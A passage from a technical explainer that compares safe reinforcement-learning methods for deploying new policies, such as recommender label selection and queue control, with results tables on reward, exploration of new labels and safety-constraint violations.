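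That experiment used a document-labelling dataset with simulated rewards, in which 2,000 of 10,000 labels were new. Kiyohara and colleagues ran it 30 times for each of three existing policies. In the table, reward is relative to the existing policy, and "new" is the share of recommendations that were new labels.

| Method | Poor existing policy: reward / new | Medium: reward / new | Near-optimal: reward / new |
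|---|---|---|---|
| 1 deployment | 1.094 / 9.1% | 1.099 / 3.2% | 1.038 / 1.1% |
| 2 deployments | 1.057 / 10.0% | 1.087 / 3.6% | 1.030 / 1.1% |
| 5 deployments | 1.032 / 10.8% | 1.010 / 6.7% | 0.968 / 2.4% |
| Existing policy, with 5% random new labels | 0.992 / 5.0% | 0.984 / 5.0% | 0.978 / 5.0% |

Two standard offline methods broke the safety constraint in all 30 runs with each existing policy, and their rewards ranged from 0.563 to 0.843. The new method never broke the constraint with one or two deployments. With five deployments, it broke the constraint in 2 of 30 runs when the existing policy was near-optimal, although the paper's text says it satisfied the constraint perfectly.

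More deployments led to more new recommendations but lower rewards. The single-deployment version, which trains entirely on old logs, had the highest reward in all three cases. The total amount of data was also fixed, so each deployment collected less when there were more of them. When the existing policy was near-optimal, a policy that chose a random new label 5 per cent of the time tried more new labels than the method did and never broke the constraint. Extra deployments may still increase rewards later by revealing good new items, but the experiment didn't measure that.

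### How much live experience each method needs

| Method | New policies run before the final one | Guarantee during learning | Performance it can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed occupancy mixture | None | Only vetted policies run | Limited to what the base policies' records support |
| Kiyohara and colleagues | Up to four | Average reward stays above a threshold, with high probability | New policies, with few untried actions at first |
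| Ni and Kamgarpour | About 18 per candidate in the example above | Every mixture is within budget on average, with high probability | Close to the best safe policy for the task |
| Zaki and colleagues | Ten per update | None | The best step-level mixture, if the search finds it |

The number of new policies alone is a poor measure of the danger. Ni and Kamgarpour's algorithm may run more new mixtures than a recommender service deploys policies, but each mixture must stay within the budget. A recommender policy can fall below its threshold if earlier gains make up for the shortfall. The improper method runs ten mixtures per update with no such limit.

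An offline optimiser predicts the cost of the policy it chooses from records of other policies, and in the four-queue experiment its weighted cost estimate was far too low. All three live methods observe new policies in operation, so they can correct such errors. But Ni and Kamgarpour's algorithm has to run a candidate some of the time before it has the evidence to discard it.

Both methods with a safety guarantee therefore need a limit on the harm a new policy can do. With a margin of 0.2, if the possible violation rises from 0.8 to 100, the new policy's first permitted weight falls from 20 per cent to 0.2 per cent, so only about one run in 500 provides evidence about it.
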